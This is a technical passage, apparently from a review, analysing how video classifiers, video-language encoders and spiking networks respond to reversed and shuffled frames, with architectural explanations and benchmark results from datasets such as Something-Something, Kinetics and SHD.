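The difference between 29% and 77% has more to do with *a* than with order. *a* is about 21 points on SSv2-Template and 2.5 on CiA-Charades, while *b* is about 8.6 points on SSv2-Template and 8.2 (77% of a 10.7-point gain) on CiA-Charades. The two tests use different scores, so the points are not strictly comparable. Oyama and colleagues had trained the model on the same templates that serve as queries in SSv2-Template, though with other clips. A variant without that part of the training scored 25.7, down from 54.0.

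The formula assumes that reversing a clip turns the order-dependent gain into an equal loss. This is plausible for CiA-Charades, where a reversed clip often shows the opposite action. It is much less plausible for SSv2-Template, because only 32 of the 174 Something-Something classes turn into one another when reversed. If the order-dependent gain vanished on reversed clips instead of becoming a loss, *a* would be 12.4 and *b* 17.1, and the true share would be 58%, twice the reported figure. Even under the formula, the share on SSv2-Template could not have exceeded 74%, because the base model scored only 14.4 on reversed clips and that score could not fall by 29.5 points to match the gain on forward clips.

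The quantity *a* is the part of the gain that remains after reversal, and it need not be purely static. It could include, for example, better recognition of how much is moving. On CiA-Charades clips with shuffled frames, the trained model scored 52.0 and the base model 52.5, so even the small *a* disappeared.

### Confidence intervals and results by class

The forward and reversed test sets contain the same clips, and a confidence interval for the drop should take this into account. With *u* and *v* as above, the standard error of the drop is approximately

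√(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Dikmen's comparison of single and batched processing has the same form and can serve as an example. With *u* = 224, *v* = 198 and *n* = 9,981, the drop is 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.66. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give an interval more than twice as wide, from −0.70 to 1.22.

The formula also assumes that the clips are independent. Dikmen calculated intervals by resampling the 100 recordings, not the 725,070 altered inputs, because all the alterations of one recording share the same speech. Similarly, when several clips are cut from the same video, the intervals need to be calculated by resampling videos, not clips.

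An interval based on clips alone leaves out any variation from training the network again with a different random start. Oyama and colleagues trained each model three times. They resampled the training runs and then the test items 10,000 times, keeping the items paired between models. The forward gain on SSv2-Template was 29.5 points, with an interval from 21.8 to 37.2 that is wide partly because there are only 174 queries. On CiA-Charades, the gain was 10.7 points, with an interval from 9.4 to 12.0. They note that three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs.

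Even a precisely measured drop in accuracy can mislead if it combines different kinds of class. For example, a test might include only classes that keep their label or swap it when reversed, with equally many clips in each class. A perfect network's accuracy under the original labels would then drop by 64 points on Jester, where 14 of these 22 classes swap labels, but by only 48 on Something-Something, where 32 of the 66 do.

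Reporting each kind of class separately is therefore better. For classes that keep their label after reversal, accuracy under the original labels is enough. Classes that swap labels need accuracy under both the original and the swapped labels. For classes with no valid label after reversal, the share of predictions that change is still informative, but accuracy isn't. Results for single classes need their own confidence intervals. With 25 test clips and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is about 16 points either way.

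## Why some architectures can notice reversal and others cannot

Some networks have a reversal drop of zero on every test set because they compute the same output whatever order the frames are in. Others can respond to order, but only through specific components, such as an asymmetric filter or a memory that fades.

### Networks that cannot register order

The simplest video classifier applies one image network, *g*, to each frame and averages the results. For a clip and its reversal, the outputs are

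*f*(*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ) = [*g*(*I*₁) + … + *g*(*I*ₙ)]/*n*

*f*(*I*ₙ, …, *I*₁) = [*g*(*I*ₙ) + … + *g*(*I*₁)]/*n*.

Both sums contain the same terms, so the outputs are equal. The same holds for every other ordering, and for a network that takes the largest value instead of the average. None of this depends on the data or the size of *g*. Further training can make *g* better at reading single frames, but it can't produce a reversal drop.

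When classes differ only in order, a model that ignores order can reach only limited accuracy. Vicente-Sola and colleagues joined event-camera recordings of three gestures into chains of four and made each of the 81 possible chains a class. At best, an order-blind model can count how often each gesture occurs. There are 15 possible sets of counts, and the model can get one chain right for each, so the ceiling is 15/81, or 18.5%. The paper mistakenly gives 16.05%, because it puts the chance of guessing the order at 1 in 36 for chains with one gesture twice and the other two once, when only 12 orders fit those counts. Their frame-by-frame network scored 16.9%, above the published ceiling but below the corrected one.

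An order-blind model can still use information from more than one frame. If the frames are a fixed time apart, a fast car appears in more widely spaced positions than a slow one, and this spacing is still visible when the frames are shuffled. Rahman found this pattern in questions about speed. Giving two families of video-language models the whole video instead of one frame raised their accuracy by 11 points, but shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by only 1 point for one family and 5 for the other.

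A network can also be almost insensitive to frame order. Xie and colleagues replaced every multi-frame filter with a single-frame one and expected reversal not to affect the result. To save memory, however, they kept two layers that take the maximum over neighbouring frames. If such a layer uses three-frame windows and moves two frames at a time, it groups a six-frame clip into frames 1–3, 3–5 and 5–6. When the clip is reversed, it groups frames 6–4, 4–2 and 2–1, which are different sets. Still, reversal changed their network's accuracy by less than a point.

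Adding up events discards their order, just as averaging over frames does. Let *H*(*x*, *y*, *p*) be the number of events with polarity *p* at pixel (*x*, *y*). This count doesn't depend on when the events happened, so changing their timestamps leaves it the same. But reversal also swaps the polarities, which exchanges the ON and OFF images. A network that adds the two images together still has a drop of exactly zero, while one that keeps them separate may have a drop even though it has no information about time. When the white ball from the earlier example rolls right, its ON events reach further right than its OFF events. The two images together therefore show which way the ball went, provided the network can detect that the ball is lighter than the background.

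Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many video models, rely on an operation called attention. If each frame is a vector *xᵢ*, attention replaces it with a weighted average over all the frames:

*yᵢ* = Σⱼ *w*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) *v*(*xⱼ*) / Σⱼ *w*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Here *w* measures how well two vectors match, and *v* is a transformation that the network learns. Both sums run over every frame, so the order of the frames doesn't affect them. When the clip is reversed, each frame gets the same new vector in a different position. The next layer receives the same vectors in reverse order, so the argument applies to it too, and averaging the final vectors removes the remaining order information. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves that the argument holds for any number of layers. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Unsupervised Video Domain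 Adaptation* (2026) applies this property, using an attention network of this kind to estimate the part of a video that stays constant over time.

### Kernels that compare frames

A temporal convolution slides a short list of weights, called a kernel, along the sequence of frames. At each position it multiplies the frames by the weights and sums the results. A 3D convolution does this over height, width and time together, which Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) describe in *Interpreting video features* as treating time like a third spatial axis. Whether a convolution responds to reversal depends on its weights.

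Suppose an image network measures how far open a door is and outputs 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 over five frames. The kernel [1, 0, −1] takes the value before each position and subtracts the value after it. Its outputs are −1, −3, −3 on this clip and 3, 3, 1 on the reversed clip (4, 3, 1, 0, 0). Most networks set negative values to zero after a convolution. The outputs then add up to 0 for the opening door and 7 for the closing one, so the kernel detects closing doors.

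The kernel [1, 2, 1] gives 1, 5, 11 on the original clip and 11, 5, 1 on the reversed one. These are the same numbers in the opposite order, so their total and their maximum don't change.

Without the step that sets negative values to zero, the outputs of [1, 0, −1] add up to −7 and 7 for the two directions. Most of the terms cancel, and the total is the first two frames minus the last two. A door that is shut at both ends of the clip would therefore give zero in both directions, however it moved in between. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review of how animals detect motion, state the general rule that a filter that only multiplies and adds has the same average response to both directions of motion, and a nonlinear step is needed afterwards to make the response to one direction larger.

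The table applies four calculations to the opening door, its reversal and a shuffled version.

| Calculation | Forward (0, 0, 1, 3, 4) | Reversed (4, 3, 1, 0, 0) | Shuffled (3, 0, 0, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the frames | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest output of [1, 2, 1] | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Total output of [1, 0, −1], ignoring signs | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Total output of [1, 0, −1], negatives set to zero | 0 | 7 | 3 |

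Adding up the frames is order-blind. The symmetric kernel is only reversal-invariant, because its largest output comes from having 3 and 4 next to each other, and shuffling separates them but reversal doesn't. The asymmetric kernel is also reversal-invariant if the network discards the sign of its output, which then measures how much the door moves but not which way. A network can learn to do this by pairing [1, 0, −1] with its mirror image [−1, 0, 1], setting negative values to zero and adding the two outputs. A reversal drop of zero therefore doesn't prove that a network is order-blind.

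Dudar and Semenov (2018) show in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* that the invariance can extend to a whole network. Their goal was for image classifiers to give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image, and the same algebra applies to time reversal. If every kernel is symmetric, flipping the input flips each layer's output, and pooling over all positions at the end removes the difference. The proof fails if the last layer gives each position its own weight.

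In *RESUME*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared similar calculations on real videos. They took features of 8 or 16 frames from existing image encoders and combined them using fixed formulas, with no training. They recorded how often reversing the clip changed the best-fitting candidate answer across 200 questions about the order of events.

Reversing a clip never changed the answer from a formula that combined the average frame with the first and last frames. Shuffling can change it, because other frames can end up first or last. Another formula used the mean, the spread and the largest size of the differences between neighbouring frames, and reversal changed its answer on 68% to 71% of clips. Only the mean responds to reversal, and it equals (last frame − first frame)/(*n* − 1), so all of these changes came from the two end frames. Reversal changed the answer on 75% to 86% of clips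 for sums that weighted each difference according to its time.

These percentages don't measure accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the text features for "A, and then B" and "B, and then A" were almost identical, so none of the formulas could have reliably picked the right order. The result still shows that the frame features contain information about direction, which averaging removes.

A temporal shift lets an image network compare frames without a temporal kernel. Before a layer processes a frame, the shift replaces some of the frame's feature channels with those of the previous frame, and often some others with those of the next. The layer then combines features from different moments as if they came from one image. Reversing the clip swaps the previous and next frames, so the shifted channels hold different features and the output can change.

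### Position codes and masks

Position codes can break the symmetry of attention. The frame with the shut door has code 1 in the forward clip and code 5 in the reversed clip, so attention works on different vectors. But if the code depends only on how far apart two frames are, reversal leaves all the distances unchanged, and the network is reversal-invariant.

If each frame keeps its original code when a clip is reversed, the network receives the same pairs of frame and code in a different order. By the argument above, attention over all frames must then give the same result as for the forward clip. This helps explain why, in Rahman's experiment, changing only the codes was enough to change the direction of events that Molmo2 reported. Molmo2 lets each frame attend to all the others, earlier and later, so it has little information about their order besides the codes and written timestamps.

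Many other video-language models use causal attention, in which a mask lets each frame attend only to itself and the frames before it. The first frame is combined with no others and the last with all of them, so reversal changes which frames go into each average. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with such a mask responds to order even without position codes. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points out that this sensitivity to order makes it possible to train causal language models without position codes. Cirrincione states the theorem for any Transformer without a position signal, but the proof assumes no mask.

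*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) separated the two sources of order in Qwen2.5-VL, its position codes and its causal mask. Reversing only the codes lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 points, while reversing the frames with their codes attached lowered it by up to 15 points. Without the mask, the second change could not have had any effect, so this model takes the order of the frames mainly from the sequence in which they arrive. Rahman found the same pattern in its successor, Qwen3-VL, but warns that Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 also differ in their training, so the mask may not fully explain the contrast between them.

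### Memory that fades

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, updates an internal state after each frame. Mänttäri and colleagues contrast this with 3D convolution, since information in a recurrent network can only flow from earlier frames to later ones. But a state alone does not make a network sensitive to order. The network also has to treat old input differently from new input. If each update only adds the new input to the state, the final state is a sum, which reversal does not change.

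Leaky spiking neurons do this automatically. In the standard model, which Oh and Lee (2026) set out in *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, the neuron's internal level shrinks by a fixed factor at each step before the new input is added. With a factor of 0.5 and inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the level after three steps is

*u*₃ = 0.25*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + *x*₃,

as long as the neuron hasn't yet sent a pulse. An input at step 1 contributes a quarter of its strength at step 3, and an input at step 3 contributes all of it. Reversal swaps the two.

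Suppose a neuron receives a weak pulse of 0.4 at step 1 and a strong pulse of 0.8 at step 3. Its internal level goes from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.9. In reverse, the level goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.6. If the neuron's threshold is 0.85, it sends a pulse for the forward sequence but not for the reversed one. It needs no recurrent connections to do this, because its internal level serves as its memory.

The strength of a pulse depends on the weight of the connection it arrives through, and training sets these weights. Training can therefore make a neuron respond to "A before B" by giving B the larger weight. If the two weights are equal, the level after step 3 is the same in both directions.

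The leaky neurons have a short memory. Vicente-Sola and colleagues got their best results with leak factors of 0.87 and 0.80, depending on the dataset. At 0.87, an input's contribution halves about every five steps, and their recordings could be 60 steps long. The network's output layer doesn't leak, so it adds up whatever the earlier layers detect, much as pooling does after a convolution.

Leak makes a spiking neuron sensitive to order, but the threshold and reset can do so too. Without leak, all inputs count equally until the neuron sends a pulse. For example, a neuron without leak that has a threshold of 2 and receives inputs of 1, 1 and −1 reaches the threshold at step 2 and sends a pulse. With the inputs reversed, its level goes from −1 to 0 to 1, so it never sends one. Vicente-Sola and colleagues found that networks of neurons without leak could also learn order.

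They also gave an ordinary frame-by-frame network a separate weight for each time step. Its output is then a sum of terms *wᵢ g*(*Iᵢ*), which changes under reversal unless the weights are symmetric in time. Each weight is tied to a fixed moment in the recording, so the weights help most when events happen at predictable times. A leaky neuron instead weights each input by how recent it is, regardless of when in the recording it arrives.

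### Delays and inputs that contain time

A delay can make a network sensitive to order by making signals sent at different times arrive together. Suppose a spot of light passes point A at step 1 and point B at step 2. If the connection from A takes one step longer than the connection from B, both signals reach the next neuron at the same time. If the spot moves the other way, B's signal arrives first and A's arrives two steps later. A neuron that needs two simultaneous pulses to reach its threshold therefore responds only to movement from A to B. In spiking networks with learned delays, training adjusts each connection's delay as well as its weight.

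Biologists have long used the same idea to explain how animals detect motion. *Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection* traces it to two studies from more than 60 years ago. In one of the resulting models, the delayed signal strengthens the response to the preferred direction, as in the example. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* explains that in the other model, the delay is on the opposite side and the delayed signal suppresses the response to the non-preferred direction.

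A network without memory can notice reversal when its input already encodes temporal order. A time surface is an image made from events, in which each pixel jumps to 1 when an event occurs there and then fades. If the value halves at each step, an edge that crosses three pixels at steps 1, 2 and 3 leaves the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are the same as the leaky neuron's weights. The reversed movement leaves 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so an ordinary image network can tell the two apart. Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of a video frame is moving, also records direction in a single image.

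A network that averages over time surfaces is blind only to the order of the finished images. Playing the surfaces backwards doesn't change the trail within each one, so the network's output stays the same. Reversing the events before computing the surfaces reverses the trails, so the network can have a reversal drop.

### Capacity and use

An architecture that can notice reversal may still learn to ignore it, because training does little to make a network use the direction of time if other cues already separate the classes.

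The kernels in I3D, the 3D network that Xie and colleagues tested, start out symmetric. Its designers took filters from an image network and copied each one to the previous, current and next frame, so a kernel begins as something like [1, 1, 1] and only training can make it asymmetric. After training on Kinetics, the lowest layers gave almost no weight to the previous and next frames, and so handled each frame nearly on its own. Higher layers spread their weights over all three frames, but spread-out weights can still be symmetric, as in [1, 2, 1], so this doesn't show that those layers can detect direction. I3D kept all its accuracy under reversal when trained on Kinetics, but lost two thirds of it when trained on Something-Something.

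Mänttäri and colleagues found a similar contrast in a 3D network and a recurrent one. Reversing the videos sharply lowered the networks' scores on Something-Something but lowered them only slightly on KTH, a small dataset of six actions such as boxing and walking.

Reversing a video cannot change the accuracy of a network that averages over single frames, because the average doesn't depend on their order. Running the test on such a network only checks the code. I3D's output can depend on frame order, so a drop of zero would reflect what the network learned from a particular dataset.

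Comparing one architecture before and after extra training more directly separates the ability to register order from the use of it. Oyama and colleagues improved their retrieval model with extra training, but the gain disappeared on shuffled CiA-Charades clips. On CiA-EPIC, a second test of opposite actions, shuffling cut the gain from 12.6 points to 0.6. The architecture had not changed, so the model must have learned to make more use of order it could already register.

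The kind of training may matter as well as the data. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* compared video encoders with fixed weights by training a small classifier on top of each with labelled clips, and concluded that only encoders trained by prediction encode the direction of an action. The classifier could only use information that the encoder had kept. But the encoders differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison can't establish that prediction is the cause.

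## How video classifiers score on reversed clips

In 2017, Xie and colleagues compared I3D, a network with filters that cover several frames at once, with I2D, a version of the same network in which every filter covers a single frame. They trained both versions on Kinetics and on Something-Something, then measured the percentage of forward and reversed clips that each one labelled correctly.

| Dataset | I3D, forward | I3D, reversed | I2D, forward | I2D, reversed |
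|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 71.1 | 71.1 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Something-Something | 45.8 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 |

The two pooling layers that I2D keeps make it slightly sensitive to frame order, so its scores change a little when the clips are reversed. Both scores rise, so the reversed clips can't have contained damaged frames or some other fault that makes single images harder to recognise.

On Kinetics, I3D beats I2D by 4.1 points on forward clips and by 3.9 on reversed ones, so the advantage of its multi-frame filters on this dataset depends little on temporal order. The filters may detect how much is moving, or the extra weights may make I3D a better image classifier.

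On Something-Something, I3D scores 11 points higher than I2D on forward clips but 20 points lower on reversed ones. I2D scores about 35% using only static appearance, so I3D's 15% on reversed clips suggests that the reversed movement often led it to predict the wrong action, probably in many cases the opposite one. I3D may also have learned fewer static cues than I2D.

Even a network that follows the action perfectly would produce some of the 15%, because Price and Damen count 34 of the 174 classes whose clips keep their label when reversed.

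In 2020, Mänttäri and colleagues ran the test on I3D and a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory preserves the spatial layout of the image. They trained both networks from scratch on KTH and on the second, larger release of Something-Something (V2), and gave both the same frames. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a class's clips that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

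| Network | KTH, forward | KTH, reversed | Something-Something V2, forward | Something-Something V2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

I3D has about nine times as many weights as the convolutional LSTM and handles time quite differently, but both networks lost nearly 80% of their score on reversed Something-Something clips and 7% on reversed KTH clips. The six KTH actions look much the same in reverse. Scenery can't explain the small drop on KTH, because its clips have plain backgrounds.

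### Five architectures on the same two datasets

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *VidConv*, tested a wider range of networks on forward, reversed and shuffled clips. Their own network, ViC-S, arranges the features of nine frames in a three-by-three grid and processes the grid as one large image. They also tested TSM, which uses temporal shifts; TimeSformer, which uses attention with position codes; UniFormer, which combines convolution with attention; and Swin-B, which applies attention within small blocks of space and time.

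The first four columns of numbers are for Something-Something V2. The last two give the drops on Kinetics, in points.

| Network | Forward | Reversed | Shuffled | Reversal drop | Kinetics: reversal drop | Kinetics: shuffling drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViC-S | 64.4 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TSM | 60.6 | 19.2 | 25.0 | 41.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| TimeSformer | 59.5 | 28.9 | 46.0 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
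| UniFormer | 67.7 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Swin-B | 69.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 | 38.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

On Something-Something, ViC-S, TSM and TimeSformer do worst on reversed clips, while UniFormer and Swin-B do worst on shuffled ones. Nguyen and colleagues note this difference but don't explain it, so the explanation that follows is inference.

A reversed clip shows smooth movement that often looks like another action from the training data. A shuffled clip doesn't look like any particular action, so a network may fall back on static appearance. ViC-S fits this account well. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a frame-by-frame network, which scored 39.8% on Something-Something, almost exactly what ViC-S scores on shuffled clips. (The frame-by-frame network is somewhat smaller than ViC-S, so the match may be partly luck.)

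UniFormer and Swin-B score far below 39.8% on shuffled clips, so shuffling must do more than remove the order of the frames. Both models combine neighbouring frames from their early layers onwards. In the paper's main comparison, UniFormer takes 16 frames from each clip and Swin-B takes 32, compared with 9 for ViC-S and 8 for TimeSformer. Neighbouring frames sampled this densely look nearly alike. Shuffling puts very different frames side by side, which gives the early layers a kind of input they never received in training.

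The Kinetics results support this. Reversal barely lowers the accuracy of UniFormer and Swin-B there, so the direction of time can't matter much to their accuracy, but shuffling still reduces it by 3 to 4 points. The other three networks lose at most 1.1 points.

TSM fits this pattern less well. It also mixes neighbouring frames throughout the network, but it does slightly worse on reversed clips than on shuffled ones. Training one architecture several times with different numbers of frames would show whether frame spacing is the cause.

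*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tested four newer encoders on clips with reordered frames. All four performed fairly well when whole segments changed places, which keeps most neighbouring frames together. When frames from different parts of the clip were interleaved, which separates neighbours, the accuracy of one encoder, VideoMAEv2, collapsed.

### Image models adapted to video

Training a video network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers often adapt a large image network instead. In probing, they leave the image network unchanged and train a small classifier on its outputs. They can also insert small trainable layers, called adapters, into the network.

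*Order Matters* (Ponbagavathi and Roitberg, 2025) compares these approaches on three datasets with many "nearly symmetric" actions, such as picking up a tool and laying it down. HRI-30 shows people working with robots, IKEA-ASM shows people assembling furniture, and Drive&Act shows people in cars. All the methods in the table use the image network DINOv2. Each cell gives the accuracy on forward clips, followed by the accuracy on reversed ones.

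| Method | HRI-30 | IKEA-ASM | Drive&Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive probing | 62.6, unaffected | 65.8, unaffected | 68.7, unaffected |
| STEP (probing with position codes) | 87.0 → 42.3 | 76.3 → 55.2 | 78.4 → 59.8 |
| ST-Adaptor (adapters) | 85.5 → 39.8 | 70.5 → 67.3 | 75.2 → 61.2 |
| M2-CLIP (adapters) | 80.5 → 37.4 | 74.9 → 68.9 | 77.7 → 59.4 |

Attentive probing uses attention to combine the features of all the frames without encoding their positions, so it ignores their order. STEP, Ponbagavathi and Roitberg's own method, adds a learned position code to each frame and a shared summary vector for the whole clip. These additions are enough to produce drops of 19 to 45 points, although the underlying image network still processes each frame separately.

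On HRI-30, two thirds of the classes are nearly symmetric. STEP correctly classifies 82% of the clips in those classes and 97% of the others. Reversing the clips lowers its accuracy by 45 points, compared with the 55 points it would lose if reversal made every correct answer in the nearly symmetric classes wrong and changed nothing else.

The results on IKEA-ASM are less uniform. Attentive probing gets 65% of the symmetric actions right without any information about order, so static cues must often distinguish them. ST-Adaptor does no better on these actions (63%), which fits its small reversal drop of 3 points. M2-CLIP gets 68% and STEP 69%, but reversing the clips lowers M2-CLIP's overall accuracy by 6 points and STEP's by 21. Two models can therefore distinguish opposite actions almost equally well but differ greatly in how much they depend on order.

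Ponbagavathi and Roitberg also examined which symmetric actions the models confused on ordinary forward clips from Drive&Act. Attentive probing correctly classified 68% of clips of someone opening a bottle but only 17% of clips of someone closing one, and it labelled 60% of the closing clips as opening. STEP raised accuracy on the closing clips to 46% and reduced the share mislabelled as opening to 40%.

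These figures can also show whether two actions differ only in order. An order-blind model gives the same answer to a clip and its reversal, so if two actions are exact mirror images in time, its accuracies on them can't add up to more than 100%. The total is 85% for opening and closing a bottle but 194% for entering and exiting the car, so the car clips must differ in something besides frame order.

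Position codes did not help with every action. STEP's accuracy on putting on sunglasses was 56%, compared with 84% for attentive probing.

### Self-supervised encoders

Many current video encoders learn from unlabelled video. V-JEPA, for example, learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE learns to fill in missing pixels. To test such encoders on reversed clips, researchers usually probe them with a classifier trained on forward clips.

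*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tested video encoders on forward and reversed versions of 1,738 clips from Something-Something V2, about ten from each class. On forward clips, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 63.6%, V-JEPA 2 scored 61.6%, VideoMAEv2 scored 43.5% and VideoPrism scored 20.6%. The two V-JEPA encoders had the highest semantic flip rates, so their predictions were sensitive to order. They also had the highest accuracy on reversed clips under the original labels, partly because their forward accuracy was so much higher. VideoPrism's predictions changed most often, but it had the smallest share of changes to the opposite action, so ranking the encoders by changed predictions alone would have misleadingly put it first.

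The paper also compared V-JEPA 2 with the original V-JEPA, which has the same architecture and training objective but learned from 2 million clips instead of 22 million. The extra data raised accuracy on the EGTEA kitchen videos by 9 points but hardly affected sensitivity to direction. The features of a Something-Something clip and its reversal had a similarity of 0.39 in the original V-JEPA and 0.41 in V-JEPA 2. When reversing an EGTEA clip changed the prediction, the new prediction was the opposite action 80% of the time for the original and 77% of the time for V-JEPA 2.

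The paper concludes that an encoder's sensitivity to temporal direction depends on its training objective, whatever the amount of data. But the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the kind of clips used. Something-Something makes up 8.4% of the smaller training set and 0.76% of the larger one, or roughly 168,000 clips in both cases, so nearly all of the extra 20 million clips were of other kinds. Those clips didn't make the encoder more sensitive to direction, but more clips like those in Something-Something might have.

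Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *TT-VidT*, controlled the training data more tightly by training several encoders on the same 1.7 million clips for the same number of passes. Their own encoder, TT-VidT, learns to reconstruct later frames from the first frame and a small set of "motion tokens", so these tokens have to encode what changed. They then reversed Something-Something clips from pairs of opposite actions and recorded which actions were predicted.

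| Encoder | Switched to the opposite action | Kept the original answer | Chose something else | Share of accuracy lost to shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT-VidT | 71.4% | 1.0% | 27.6% | 50.9% |
| VideoMAE | 38.6% | 20.9% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| DisMo | 34.5% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 31.9% |
| DINOv3, single frame | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

TT-VidT and VideoMAE both lost half their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, so they would have seemed equally sensitive to time on a shuffling test alone. On reversed clips, TT-VidT switched its prediction to the opposite action almost twice as often as VideoMAE. Yeh and colleagues conclude that VideoMAE depends on frame order just as much as TT-VidT but distinguishes forward from backward less reliably.

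They also mirrored clips from left to right. The single-frame control then switched to the mirror-image action on 37% of clips, even though it cannot detect movement. An object's position in one frame may be enough to suggest its direction, since something near the left edge is more likely to be about to move right. Reversing a clip leaves every individual frame unchanged, so the control never switched on reversed clips.

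All of these encoders were weak because they were deliberately trained at a small scale. TT-VidT scored 26% on Something-Something V2, VideoMAE 15% and DisMo 13%, while the public release of V-JEPA 2 scores about 70%. The experiment compares training methods at that scale and provides little evidence about the best versions of each.

Researchers can also study an encoder by training a classifier on its fixed features to tell whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) used a linear classifier. Accuracy was 81% with V-JEPA's features, 65% with VideoMAE's and 57% with those of ViCLIP, which learns by matching videos to text. SigLIP, an image encoder, also reached 65%, so VideoMAE's training on video gave it no advantage over SigLIP in this test.

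Bagad and Zisserman found something similar when they tested how well encoders tell opposite actions apart. Concatenating the DINOv2 features of 16 frames in order generally matched or beat much larger video models such as VideoMAE. The classifier on top can then weight the first frames differently from the last, which makes the whole system sensitive to direction.

### Dataset against architecture

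The five networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested have an average reversal drop of 38.8 points on Something-Something and 0.2 on Kinetics. Individual drops on Something-Something range from 31 to 44 points. The difference between the datasets accounts for about 97% of the variance in the ten drops.

That figure depends on which datasets and networks were compared. The two datasets are near opposite extremes, and all five networks can detect frame order. Including a network like I2D, whose drop is close to zero on both datasets, would make the architecture matter more.

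A difference in scores between datasets could also have several causes, because each network was tested on the same dataset it was trained on. Kinetics and Something-Something differ in their footage as well as their labels. Many Kinetics activities, such as playing the violin, keep their label when reversed, so a network can use motion to recognize them without losing accuracy on reversed clips.

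*Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) comes closer to separating the labels from the footage. It tested models that search for the clip matching a text description, using two sets of descriptions for Something-Something V2: SSv2-T, which uses the dataset's general templates, and SSv2-L, which names the actual objects. Scores are the percentage of searches in which the top-ranked clip was correct.

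| Model | SSv2-T, forward | SSv2-T, reversed | SSv2-L, forward | SSv2-L, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 78.7 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 39.8 |
| TeachCLIP | 75.5 | 36.2 | 48.0 | 39.4 |
| The paper's model | 81.8 | 38.3 | 51.5 | 37.0 |

Reversal lowered CLIP4Clip's score by 54% with the templates but only 17% with the objects named. The footage comes from the same dataset and the model has the same design, so the wording is the most likely cause of the gap. If a description mentions a cup, a model can rule out most clips by looking for one, and it needs the direction of movement only to choose among the rest.

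Architecture has more influence on how much a model's score drops under reversal when order is useful for predicting the labels but not essential. With descriptions that name the objects, the paper's model lost 28% of its score, while the other two lost 17% and 18%. On IKEA-ASM, where static cues often reveal the action, the three order-sensitive methods lost between 3 and 21 points, whereas on HRI-30 they all lost between 43 and 46 points.

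## How spiking networks and event-based benchmarks respond to reversal

The most thorough reversed test of spiking networks is the one that Yu and colleagues ran on the spoken digits of SHD.

Both networks have two layers of 128 spiking neurons and no recurrent connections. In one, each neuron also has a learned delay. This adds few parameters, because there is one delay per neuron but one weight per connection.

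Spiking networks are hard to train because each neuron either sends a spike or doesn't. A tiny change in a weight therefore usually has no effect, which gives the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust it. Yu and colleagues use the usual solution, a surrogate gradient, in which the algorithm treats the all-or-nothing step as a smooth curve when it calculates adjustments. They wanted to know whether networks trained this way learn to use the timing of spikes or only their number.

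The number of spikes in each channel gives away a lot about which digit someone spoke, so they tested three versions of the data:

- The whole version is the original dataset.
- The filtered version keeps only the channels that have at least two spikes in every recording. If fewer than 1% of recordings fell short on a channel, Yu and colleagues usually removed those recordings and kept the channel. They then cut every class to the size of the smallest.
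- The equalised version starts from the filtered one and deletes spikes at random until each channel has the same number in every recording.

On the equalised version, the count-only network that they used for comparison can only guess, which gives 5%. On forward recordings from this version, the spiking network without delays scored 23.32% and the one with delays 47.86%. On a similar dataset of spoken commands, where guessing gives 2.8%, they scored 14.69% and 32.60%. So both networks had learned to use timing, and delays roughly doubled the score. (Deleting spikes also damages the timing, so these scores probably understate how much information it holds in the original recordings.)

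### Spoken digits played backwards

Yu and colleagues plot the accuracies on reversed recordings without listing the values. They report that both spiking networks did worse than the count-only network on the whole version, about as well on the filtered version, and better on the equalised version.

Moving reversed spikes to random times raised accuracy on the whole version because it gradually removed the misleading timing but preserved the spike counts. The same procedure lowered accuracy on forward recordings, where the timing was helpful. The network with delays dropped to the accuracy achievable from spike counts alone once about 80% of the spikes had been moved. When all the spikes are moved, forward and reversed recordings become indistinguishable, so their accuracy curves must meet.

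Yu and colleagues conclude that the whole version contains a lot of timing information that misleads the networks when reversed, and that filtering and equalising remove much of it. That is plausible, but the count-only network's accuracy also changes between versions. On the equalised version it is 5%, which is chance level, so a spiking network could score lower only by doing worse than guessing. The spiking networks' move from below the count-only network to above it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The drop from forward to reversed accuracy on each version would be easier to interpret.

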